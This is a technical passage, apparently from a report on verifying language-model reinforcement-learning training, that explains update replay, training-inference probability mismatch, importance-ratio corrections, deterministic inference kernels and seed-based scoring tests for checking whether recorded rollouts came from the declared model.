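The declared settings have to be exact. Naming "GRPO" is not enough, because implementations calculate advantages differently. In the earlier example of a group with four successes out of sixteen, each success had an advantage of +1.73, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 16 to get the variance. Software that divides by 15, the usual rule for estimating variance from a sample, gives +1.68. Some GRPO variants don't divide by the standard deviation at all, which gives +0.75.

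The final comparison should cover the 32-bit master weights and the optimizer moments as well as the 16-bit weights. Because so few of the 16-bit weights change at each step, a loose comparison of them could pass even if the developer had skipped the update. For the same reason, the verifier should measure any mismatch relative to the size of the update, not the size of the weights.

### Why an honest replay can fail

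The simplest cause of a mismatch is an incomplete checkpoint. AdamW, a common optimizer, moves almost every weight by the full learning rate on the first step if its moments start from zero. In the middle of a run, most weights move less, so a verifier that restores the weights but not the moments computes a different update. The checkpoint also needs to include the random-number state if the trainer shuffles rollouts into mini-batches or randomly switches off parts of the network.

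Filtering, averaging and padding rules can also change the update. Suppose the trainer drops 64 of the 256 groups in a batch because all the rewards within each group are equal. If it averages the loss over the remaining 192 groups instead of all 256, the gradient is a third larger. The GRPO loss given earlier averages over the tokens of each rollout first, so a rollout of 5,000 tokens counts as much as one of 15,000. An implementation that averages over all tokens in the batch gives the longer rollout three times the weight. The trainer and the verifier must also both leave out padding, the blank tokens that bring rollouts to a common length.

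Even with identical inputs and rules, the order of additions can change the result, because computers round after each one. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. A gradient sums contributions from millions of tokens across many chips, so reproducing it exactly generally requires the same software, type of chip and division of work.

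retrain's *Exact-Input Optimizer-Batch Replay*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning package, gives an example of how large the effect can be. The page describes a tool that saves one real batch just before the optimizer step, along with the random-number state and hashes of the settings and starting weights. The tool can then repeat the update without loading a dataset, contacting an environment or generating any text. In the first test on a GPU, the original run and the replay had the same inputs and the same loss but ended with different weights. A second replay differed by a similar amount. The gap between two updates was 8.2 to 8.4% of the size of the update itself.

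The documentation attributes this gap to nondeterministic GPU arithmetic. An optimizer such as AdamW could amplify small rounding differences enough to produce it. This tool replays only the first step of a run. On that step, AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is close to zero, rounding can flip its sign and reverse the move. Reversing the move for one weight in 570 would be enough to make two updates differ by 8.4%.

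The tool is designed to compare the speed and memory use of different software settings, and a verifier would need to modify it before using it. It saves the batch after the trainer has computed the advantages, so a replay wouldn't reveal whether the developer computed them incorrectly. An audit should start from the recorded rewards and recompute the advantages.

### Two probabilities for the same token

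Reinforcement learning adds a source of error that supervised replay doesn't have. The trainer and the inference engine load the same weights but run different software, often at different numerical precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This is the training-inference mismatch. Three probabilities matter for each recorded token:

- $q$, which the inference engine computed when it sampled the token
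- $p_{\text{old}}$, which the trainer computes using the weights that generated the token
- $p_\theta$, which the trainer computes using the weights it is now adjusting

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the total gap into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}$$

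The first part is the policy lag, which comes from changes to the weights since the rollouts were generated. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the two programs, which remains even when the weights are identical. In their experiments, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training, while the lag grew as the trainer updated the weights.

The clipped loss divides each token's current probability by an "old" one, which developers obtain in two ways. With recomputation, the trainer scores the recorded tokens before the first update and uses the resulting probability, $p_{\text{old}}$. With bypass, the trainer uses the engine's value, $q$. Suppose a token from a successful rollout had a probability of 0.30 in the engine and 0.27 in the trainer, and after some updates the trainer gives it 0.33. Under recomputation the ratio is 0.33/0.27, or 1.22, which is above the clipping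 limit of 1.2, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. Under bypass the ratio is 0.33/0.30, or 1.10, so the token still contributes. A verifier that used the wrong method would therefore compute a different update even if the record were honest.

Asynchronous training adds another choice to declare, which is whether the trainer takes its old probability from the weights that generated the rollout or from its own weights just before the current batch. Li and colleagues tried the second option with PPO while leaving the engine's weights unchanged for 40 steps. The trained model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles fell to zero, compared with 46.5% when the engine always had the latest weights.

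### How much the mismatch matters

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the numerical discrepancy by comparing two inference engines, VeXact and the popular vLLM, under the same training setup. VeXact's token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It shares the trainer's model code and uses batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines whose results don't depend on which other requests the chip is processing.

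The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved at first but declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

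The next experiments used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4. Bypass divides by the right probability, but the trainer still computes the gradient with its own arithmetic, so an update that looks like an improvement in the trainer may not be one in the engine. VeXact also did better in runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model. These experiments all used math problems and fairly small models, so they don't show how often large commercial runs collapse this way.

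The average discrepancy in these runs was small, but in some batches the largest gap in log-probability was close to 1, meaning one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. A verifier therefore can't assume that its own engine's probabilities are close enough to replace the recorded ones.

### Importance-ratio corrections

Many developers correct for the mismatch by weighting each token's loss by $p_{\text{old}}/q$. This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate averages under one distribution using samples from another. If the trainer assigns a token twice the probability that the engine did, the token is underrepresented in the rollouts, and a weight of 2 corrects for this.

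Using the exact ratio is risky because a few extreme tokens can dominate the gradient. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the odds that the two programs gave to each token in a trained mixture-of-experts model. The ratio of the trainer's odds to the engine's averaged about 7, but the square of that ratio averaged 9.2 million. Truncated importance sampling limits the effect of extreme tokens by capping the weight at a constant $C$. Li and colleagues credit the technique to a 2025 paper by Feng Yao and others, and use a cap of 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the cap as trading a small bias for bounded variance.

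Another correction, IcePop, ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues' calibrated importance sampling sets a tighter cap for high-probability tokens, because the same percentage difference in odds has less effect on their ratio. If the trainer's odds are 10% higher than the engine's, the ratio is 1.05 for a token that the trainer gives a probability of 0.5, but only 1.001 for one at 0.99. Some systems reject an entire rollout if its total mismatch is too large.

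| Method | Ratio inside the clip | Extra weight on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ | None |
| Bypass | $p_\theta/q$ | None |
| Truncated importance sampling | $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ | $\min(p_{\text{old}}/q,\ C)$ |
| IcePop | $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ | $p_{\text{old}}/q$, or 0 outside the allowed range |
| Calibrated importance sampling | $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ | $\min(p_{\text{old}}/q,\ 1+\lambda(1-p_{\text{old}}))$ |
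| Rejection of whole rollouts | $p_\theta/q$ | 1, or 0 for every token in a rejected rollout |

The developer chooses the constant $\lambda$. In the VeXact experiments, combining truncation with rejection of whole rollouts came closest to the run without mismatch. In Li and colleagues' tests, truncation worked well when the engine used low-precision weights but less well when its weights were 40 steps old, reaching 20.9% accuracy in that case.

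All these methods except plain recomputation use $q$, which the replay must take from the record because rerunning the engine could give a different value. The engine may be processing other requests at the same time, have newer software, or no longer hold a cache that older weights produced. The verifier can recover the trainer's $p_{\text{old}}$ more easily by recomputing it with the right weights and the trainer's own software.

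The developer also has to record $q$ as the probability with which the engine actually sampled the token. If the engine excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, the remaining tokens become more likely. For example, if the remaining tokens' original probabilities add up to 0.90, a token with an original probability of 0.45 has a 0.50 chance of being selected. Li and colleagues advise reporting the probability after this adjustment.

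The record should also keep each value at the precision the trainer used, because rounding error can affect training. For very confident tokens, Yu and colleagues' cap became narrower than the rounding error in the stored log-probabilities, so their method was correcting rounding error. Average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 29.02% until they set a minimum width for the cap.

Some corrections also involve decisions that affect the rest of the run. Li and colleagues' method loads fresh weights into the engine when a few large ratios begin to dominate the batch. Rounding could put the verifier's result on the other side of the threshold for reloading, so the developer should record when each reload happened.

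### Replaying the choice of experts

Yu and colleagues identify differences in expert routing as a major cause of extreme ratios in mixture-of-experts models. Developers can prevent these differences by reusing earlier routing choices. What a verifier needs depends on where those choices came from.

A typical system processes each token three times: the engine generates it, the trainer scores it to obtain $p_{\text{old}}$, and the trainer processes it again to compute the update. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* distinguishes two ways of reusing routing choices. Recompute routing replay saves the choices from the scoring pass and uses them in the update, which keeps routing fixed as the weights change but doesn't remove routing differences between the trainer and the engine. It has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch,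 because the weights are the same in both trainer passes. Rollout routing replay uses the engine's choices in both trainer passes, so routing stays fixed during updates and matches the engine's. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the two methods R2 and R3, respectively.

With R2, a verifier that can reproduce the trainer's arithmetic exactly can recover the routing by repeating the scoring pass. With R3, the routing comes from the engine, so the developer has to save it. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes a system that sends the routing to the trainer in the same package as the token IDs and masks, so archiving that package would also preserve the routing.

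### Exact matches and tolerances

A verifier can require the new state to match bit for bit or accept small differences. In ReplayAudit, Xia and colleagues require an exact match. Their 2,100 exact steps were split across models with 7 billion parameters (900 steps), 8 billion (900) and 14 billion (300). These experiments tested LoRA fine-tuning on batches from a fixed dataset, not reinforcement learning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the updates were also much smaller than in the example run.

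Xia and colleagues tested the full audit on a 100-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model. They saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. After the developer's side sealed its records, ten steps were chosen at random. The verifier accepted the first seven and stopped at the eighth, where the recorded update size was zero but the replayed one was 0.085. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because it had to rebuild the state before each chosen step. It never reached the skipped update, which a separate check caught.

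ReplayAudit can also focus its checks on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. When the learning rate was four times too high on five steps, this cut the median audit time by 49% compared with purely random selection. When five updates were skipped, the audit took 38% longer, because those steps didn't look unusual. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real verifier wouldn't have. A dishonest developer could also report figures that make a bad step look ordinary.

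Exact replay requires matching hardware and software, and it slows the original training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic arithmetic and record-keeping added 13.4% to the training time with sequences of 512 tokens and 49.9% with 2,048. The example run's rollouts are 10,000 tokens long, so the slowdown there could be greater.

*OVIG* avoids this by accepting small differences between devices. The verifier replays a stretch of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with its own final weights and once with the developer's. It compares the two gradients value by value and checks the whole spread of differences against a limit set beforehand from honest runs. In tests with ten types of GPU, a limit calibrated on 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps.

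Xia and colleagues reject tolerances because they leave room for cheating. An attack designed to change selected predictions while staying within the limits failed every time against *OVIG*, even when the verifier replayed 2,000 steps at a time. The same attack succeeded, even over a single step, against the comparison of weight distances from proof of learning, which Shavit's design uses. *OVIG* does not cover attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state.

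None of the four training tasks in *OVIG* was reinforcement learning, and the clipped loss might need a different limit. A token whose ratio is 1.1999 on one device and 1.2001 on another contributes to the gradient on the first but not on the second. Many such tokens could make honest replays differ more than they do in supervised training. But the differences wouldn't change the data, because the verifier uses the recorded rollouts even after its weights have drifted slightly from the developer's.

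### False inputs that a replay accepts

A match proves that this batch, from this starting state, produces this update. The replay takes everything in the batch as given, including the engine's probabilities, so a developer could falsify those probabilities to steer training without changing any text or reward. Suppose the engine and the trainer both gave a token a probability of 0.30, but the developer records the engine's probability $q$ as 0.15. With a cap of 2, truncated importance sampling doubles that token's weight. If the developer records 0.90, the weight falls to a third. The replay would match in both cases, because the trainer used the recorded numbers.

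The verifier can check for this with little extra computation, since the replay already computes $p_{\text{old}}$ for every token. In an honest run of a dense model, the recorded $q$ should nearly always be close to $p_{\text{old}}$, so frequent large gaps would be suspicious. Mixture-of-experts models naturally produce more large gaps, so false ones are easier to hide.

Plausible probabilities still don't show where the text came from. If another model wrote the rollouts, the developer could run them through the declared policy to get a plausible $q$ for each token, and every update would replay correctly.

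## Generating the same rollouts again, token for token

The most direct way to test where a rollout came from is to generate it again. The verifier loads the declared policy version, supplies the same prompt, sampling settings and random seed, and compares the new tokens with the recorded ones. A match over thousands of tokens is strong evidence that the declared policy wrote the text. Regeneration can also expose a developer that generated 64 attempts and kept the 16 it preferred, if the two sides agreed beforehand how to calculate each seed, for example from the step, prompt and attempt number. Otherwise, the developer could try many seeds and record only the ones it liked.

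With standard inference software, the same prompt, weights and seed often produce different text. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers used to pick tokens, but the token probabilities shift slightly from one run to the next.

### Why the arithmetic varies

The shifts come from rounding. As with gradients, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders.

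Thinking Machines Lab identifies batch size, which changes throughout a run as requests arrive and finish, as the main cause of the changing order. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum alone, but in a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and combines the partial results. Engineers often blamed parallel hardware. The order does vary from run to run with atomic adds, in which many cores each add a number to a shared total as they finish, but text generation rarely uses them, and a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication normally returns the same bits.

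There are exceptions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that a routine for unpacking compressed weights used atomic adds, so repeated runs gave different probabilities. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of model outputs, 4 of 20 repeat generations on the same input differed from the original, and the kernel responsible is still unknown.

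Anything else that regroups the additions has the same effect as batch size. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across several chips and then adds their partial results, so the rounding differs between two chips and four. Processing a prompt in one pass groups its tokens differently from reusing stored results for its first half. A software update can bring new kernels, which may also group the additions differently. Results also depend on the type of chip, though not on the individual chip. Cankaya got identical results from two versions of the H100 and from its successor, the H200, but different ones from the older A100.

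### From a rounding error to a different rollout

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first token if the number is below that token's probability. The developer's engine computed that probability as 0.3000, and the verifier's computes 0.3001. The engines pick different tokens only if the draw falls between those values, which happens once in 10,000 draws. But every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts diverge after a single mismatch.

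A model can respond differently to the same request even without random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same request 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

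If each token has a chance $p$ of flipping, independently of the others, the chance of reproducing a rollout of $L$ tokens in full is $(1-p)^L$. With one flip in 10,000 tokens, the example run's rollouts would give

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.368 \qquad\qquad (1 - 0.0001)^{160{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

for one rollout and for a group of 16. The verifier would reproduce a single rollout about 37% of the time and a whole group about once in nine million attempts. To reproduce a group 99% of the time, it would need a flip rate below one in 16 million tokens. For a whole step of 4,096 rollouts, the limit is about one in four billion.

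Flips can be more common than one in 10,000. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems, with fixed seeds and up to 8,192 tokens per answer. They tried 12 combinations of batch size and number of chips, and every problem got 12 different answers.

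Most of these differences don't affect whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Those 33 changes could still alter rewards, and therefore the GRPO update.

### Making each result independent of the batch

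Batch-invariant kernels, such as VeXact's, keep other requests from affecting a result by fixing the order of additions in every operation that computes sums. In the usual kind of language model there are three:

- **Normalization**, which rescales the values that represent each token. One core handles each token from start to finish, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The software uses one kernel configuration for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version lost about 20% of its speed compared with NVIDIA's standard library.
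- **Attention**, which combines information from all earlier tokens. After a long text this is too much work for one core, so engines divide it among several. A typical engine might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250, with the number of blocks depending on how busy the chip is. The batch-invariant version fixes the block size instead, giving three blocks of 256 and one of 232 however busy the chip is.

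The random draws must also be repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the inference engine SGLang adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a hash of the request's seed, so other requests can't affect it.

Some systems keep the ordinary kernels and fix the batch shape instead. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape because batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard version in its tests. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout for each deployment. In reinforcement learning, padding would waste computation near the end of each batch, when only a few long rollouts are still running.

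*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that generates text at full speed, checks it against a recomputation in a fixed order, and rolls back any tokens that differ. Its overhead rises with the share of requests that must be reproducible. This makes it poorly suited to audits, where every rollout must be reproducible because the verifier might pick any of them.

### Demonstrations

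Most teams that applied these methods to reinforcement learning wanted to remove the training-inference mismatch, not to support audits. Only some of them tested whether a second run produced the same text.

LMSYS and the developers of slime, a reinforcement learning framework, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO twice and got identical training curves. The trainer also had to be deterministic, so the team went back to an older attention kernel because the newer one didn't compute gradients reproducibly. Xin and colleagues later found a gap in SGLang's deterministic mode. Seeded rollouts changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method, such as always taking the most likely token. A developer could therefore break its own replay by running evaluations on the same engine during training.

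In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, engineers compared every kernel call in the inference engine with its counterpart in TorchTitan, a training program, until both computed identical probabilities. The run used a single machine that alternated between generating and training, a setup the post acknowledges is uncommon at large scale.

Batch invariance alone doesn't help if the number of chips changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, batch-invariant kernels still left about eight different answers per problem across the 12 combinations. They solve this by adding numbers in a fixed tree. To add eight partial results, the software first adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, then adds the last two sums. With two chips, each computes one half of the tree, and with four chips, each computes one pair. The additions are the same either way, and all 12 combinations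 produced the same text.

In the August 2026 post *IsoExec*, Jiang extends the fixed tree to other ways of dividing a model among chips, including placing different experts on different chips. IsoExec also records every choice that affects rounding in a "contract", and the trainer and engine compare hashes of the contract before they run. A developer could give the verifier the same hash to commit to its numerical settings. Jiang claims zero mismatch only for the operations the contract covers.

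Xin and colleagues' *Detent* comes closest to the example run, because its tests include a 70-billion-parameter dense model. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine switches between them as the batch changes. *Detent* keeps those kernels and holds constant the few values that determine which one the engine uses.

| Work | Model and set-up | Result | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
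| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | All 1,000 answers identical, in the separate test on the 235-billion-parameter model | 62% |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on one H200, answers of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | Two identical GRPO runs | 34% on average |
| vLLM | Qwen3 1.7B on one machine, school mathematics | Trainer and engine agree exactly | 140% for the whole run |
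| Zhang and colleagues | Four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, in 9 or 12 combinations of batch size and chips | Identical text in every combination | 22–63%, for Qwen3-8B on four H20 chips |
| Jiang | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on eight H100s, 50 steps | Trainer and engine agree on covered operations | 31% for generation, 25% for the whole step |
| Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s, school mathematics | 512 of 512 seeded rollouts reproduced | 15% |

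The last result suggests that reproducible generation is practical at the example run's scale. In Jiang's baseline, generation took about half of each step's time. If the example run splits its time the same way, 15% slower generation would make each step about 7% longer, not counting the slowdown from a deterministic trainer. But Xin and colleagues measured speed on outputs of 1,024 tokens, a tenth as long as the example run's outputs, and their guarantee holds only while the chips, software and fixed values stay the same.

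The vLLM and Jiang experiments both finished generating each batch before updating the weights, so their results don't cover rollouts generated by more than one policy version. A verifier could in principle regenerate such a rollout by starting from the first token and loading each new version at the token where the original run recorded the switch. This would also rebuild the cache entries computed with the older weights.

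All these results come from testing, which can cover only some of the possible batches. *Vosti* (2026) provides machine-checked proofs, for a single-GPU engine, that batching and caching never change the sequence of operations used to compute a token.

### The determinism mode in verl

Reproducible generation also depends on the software around the engine. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* (2026), document a mode in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, that is meant to make two runs with the same settings produce bit-identical reward curves. It works at five layers:

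1. **Training software.** The mode sets all random seeds and selects deterministic kernels where they exist.
2. **Process settings.** Every process receives the same settings before it starts, including one that fixes how Python orders certain data.
3. **Inference engine.** vLLM runs with batch-invariant kernels and a seed for each request.
4. **Scheduling.** Each request has a fixed priority and goes to a server by a repeatable rule, so arrival times don't matter.
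5. **Reward model.** It scores one rollout at a time.

The mode typically lowers throughput by 10 to 30%, and by more with a reward model. Hu and colleagues recommend it for debugging, regression tests and research, and advise leaving it off in production. The mode supports only single-turn rollouts, so it can't be used for most agent training.

The mode would need some changes for an audit. If an operation has no deterministic version, verl issues a warning and continues, whereas LMSYS's settings stop the run. The seed rule could also cause trouble with GRPO. According to the documentation, a request's seed is the server's number plus a shared base seed, so two attempts at the same prompt on the same server would presumably produce the same text. Deriving the seed from the attempt number would avoid this.

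*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for pretraining, post-training and inference, rather than just as a debugging aid, with "minimal performance overhead". That is DeepSeek's own assessment, but it suggests that the slowdowns in the open-source tools are partly due to a lack of optimization.

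### Recording the order of operations instead

The developer could also run its engine at full speed and record what determined the order of operations, leaving the verifier to reproduce it. Cankaya tested this with unmodified inference software. The record needs:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format the engine used
- the division of the model across chips
- all software versions and custom kernels
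- the batch size at each forward pass

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per pass. If the engine processes prompts and generates text in the same pass, the record must also include the length of each sequence.

With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results unless a kernel used atomic adds. This held even for several mixture-of-experts models with about 120,000 tokens of context. The number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their content never did. A verifier could therefore replay one rollout by filling the rest of the batch with dummy text, but with a batch of 64 this would take about as much compute as replaying all 64 rollouts. Reproducing the real batch and checking every rollout in it would be better.

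The verifier doesn't necessarily need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of a GPU. For Qwen3-4B, it exactly matched the feed-forward layers on four types of chip. On an A100, it also matched all 71 million values compared in the attention calculation for 4,000 tokens of text, and a full pass through the model's 36 layers. The main failure occurred on the H100 with inputs under 250 tokens, and involved a proprietary NVIDIA kernel that the program can't imitate. These tests compared internal values for given text and didn't regenerate a sampled rollout. The program doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models.

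This approach adds almost no work for the developer, and the verifier's work depends on how much it samples. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would keep about three server processors busy, or at least 30 after allowing for the overhead of imitating a GPU. With that sample, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported one record in 1,000. By the same figures, checking one rollout from the example run would take a processor at least 14 minutes, and checking a full step of 4,096 would take at least 41 processor-days.

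Full-speed generation also produces rounding differences that depend on batch size, which batch-invariant kernels would remove. If the developer secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones, the true batches would be larger than the recorded ones, and the rounding could reveal it. Some neighboring batch sizes give identical results, so this evidence is incomplete. It also disappears if the verifier simply reruns the work on another type of chip, because the difference between chips hides the effect of batch size.

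Cankaya's list may be too short for some engines. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the state of the prompt cache, the cache's history of reuse and the order of requests, and describes even this longer list as necessary but not sufficient. The cache matters in GRPO because all 16 attempts at a prompt begin with the same text, which an engine may process once and reuse.

A more radical option is to avoid floating-point numbers altogether. Integer sums don't depend on order, and *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical output on a CPU and a GPU. But the paper compares the speed of its method only with that of its own slowest version, so its speed relative to ordinary inference is unclear.

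### Faster generation and its effect on replay

Generation takes so much of the time in reinforcement learning that developers look for ways to speed it up, and some of these change the text. One is quantization, which stores weights or intermediate values in fewer bits. A verifier can replay quantized rollouts if, for every policy version, it has the same quantized weights or can recreate them exactly. Some 8-bit formats are harder to replay because, as Xin and colleagues point out, they scale values using the whole batch, so one request's content can change another's result. Replaying a request with dummy text in place of the others would then fail. Scaling each token separately, or using fixed scales, avoids the problem.

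A quantized engine can be perfectly repeatable and still be bad for training if its probabilities are too far from the trainer's. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) considers 8-bit weights and activations safe for rollouts but an 8-bit key-value cache unsafe. Verma also describes a quantization method that changed which experts a model used mid-rollout.

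In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the policy checks them all in one pass. If the policy gives a proposed token probability $p$ and the draft model gives it $d$, the engine accepts it with probability $\min(1, p/d)$ and otherwise draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution. For example, it accepts a token with $p = 0.4$ and $d = 0.5$ four times out of five. In exact arithmetic, the rollouts follow the same distribution as ordinary ones. But the same seed can produce different text with and without a draft model, because each result also depends on the proposed tokens. Checking several tokens at once also changes the order of additions, which can change the rounding. The verifier therefore needs the draft model and the number of tokens it proposed each time. The developer must also record which version of the draft model the engine used for each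 rollout if it is retrained to keep up with the policy.

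## Testing whether recorded rollouts came from the declared model

A verifier can test whether a rollout came from the declared policy version without generating it again. In this method, called scoring, the verifier runs the recorded tokens through that policy in one pass and checks whether the policy would plausibly have produced them. Rounding differences affect scoring much less than regeneration because a scoring pass always continues from the recorded text. A disagreement at token 500 therefore doesn't affect the comparison at token 501.

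Scoring is also faster than generating. An inference engine generates one token at a time and reads all the weights from memory for each one. In the example run, it reads 140 GB of weights 10,000 times for every batch of rollouts, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data. The verifier already has the text, so it can process all 10,000 tokens together and read the weights once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this makes processing three to five times faster, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates three to ten times.

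A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would be stronger evidence, but it is far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The practical tests are statistical. The verifier scores each token, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with a limit set from honest runs.

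In agent training, the verifier scores only the tokens that the policy generated and takes the tool replies between them as given. If several policy versions generated a rollout, the verifier switches versions at the same points as the original engine and handles the cache the same way.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the recorded tokens:

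$$C = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(o_t \mid \text{all earlier text})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens the policy chose. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. Text from a different model tends to contain more tokens that the declared policy would rarely pick, which raises the average. The test needs no seed or extra records, and a verifier that replays the update already has these probabilities.

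Average cross-entropy depends heavily on the text, even when the declared policy wrote it. A list of consecutive numbers, for example, has a lower cross-entropy than a list of random numbers. Many different texts also share the same average. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the test did little better than chance against a reduced-precision model deliberately adjusted to match the expected value. For some faults, such as quantization, it also needed five to ten times as many tokens as a test that uses the seed.

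Other tests compare the whole distribution of outputs with that of a reference model. Karvonen and colleagues describe one that generated about 100 reference answers per prompt but could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. A verifier who can obtain the seed can get a stronger result with less work.

### Comparing each token with the seed's choice

Like SGLang, most modern engines add seeded noise to each token's score and pick the highest total. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, makes use of this. For token $i$ with score $\ell_i$ (its logit), noise $g_i$ and temperature $T$, the total is

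$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The noise added to the logits follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is selected with exactly its assigned probability. A verifier with the seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token should have been selected, although small rounding differences in the logits may change the result.

For each position, the verifier does the following:

1. It computes the logits from the recorded text and adds the noise from the seed.
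2. It finds the token $\hat{t}$ with the highest total.
3. It subtracts the total of the recorded token $t^*$, which gives the gap $\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$.
4. It caps very large gaps, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the average.

If the recorded token is the one the verifier would have picked, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 14.20 for "river", 14.18 for "stream" and 11.20 for "lake". If the recorded token is "stream", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it is "lake", the gap is 3.00, and the developer probably used a different model, seed or setting. If the declared sampling settings would have excluded the recorded token, the gap is infinite before the cap is applied.

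Other engines give each token an interval between 0 and 1 as wide as its probability, and pick the token whose interval contains a random number $u$. Karvonen and colleagues adapt the test by asking how likely $u$ would be to fall in the recorded token's interval if it carried a small random error with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{score} = \log\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b-u}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-u}{\sigma}\right) + \varepsilon\right]$$

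The interval runs from $a$ to $b$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose the recorded token covers 0.30 to 0.45, and $\sigma$ is 0.001. The difference inside the brackets is about 0.46 for a draw of 0.2999, which narrowly misses the interval, and practically zero for a draw of 0.25.

### How many tokens the seed test needs

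Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used nine configurations of each model, with about a million output tokens per configuration. One configuration was the reference. Four were honest variations that used different chips, divided the model differently across chips, or used different inference software. The other four each had one deliberate fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

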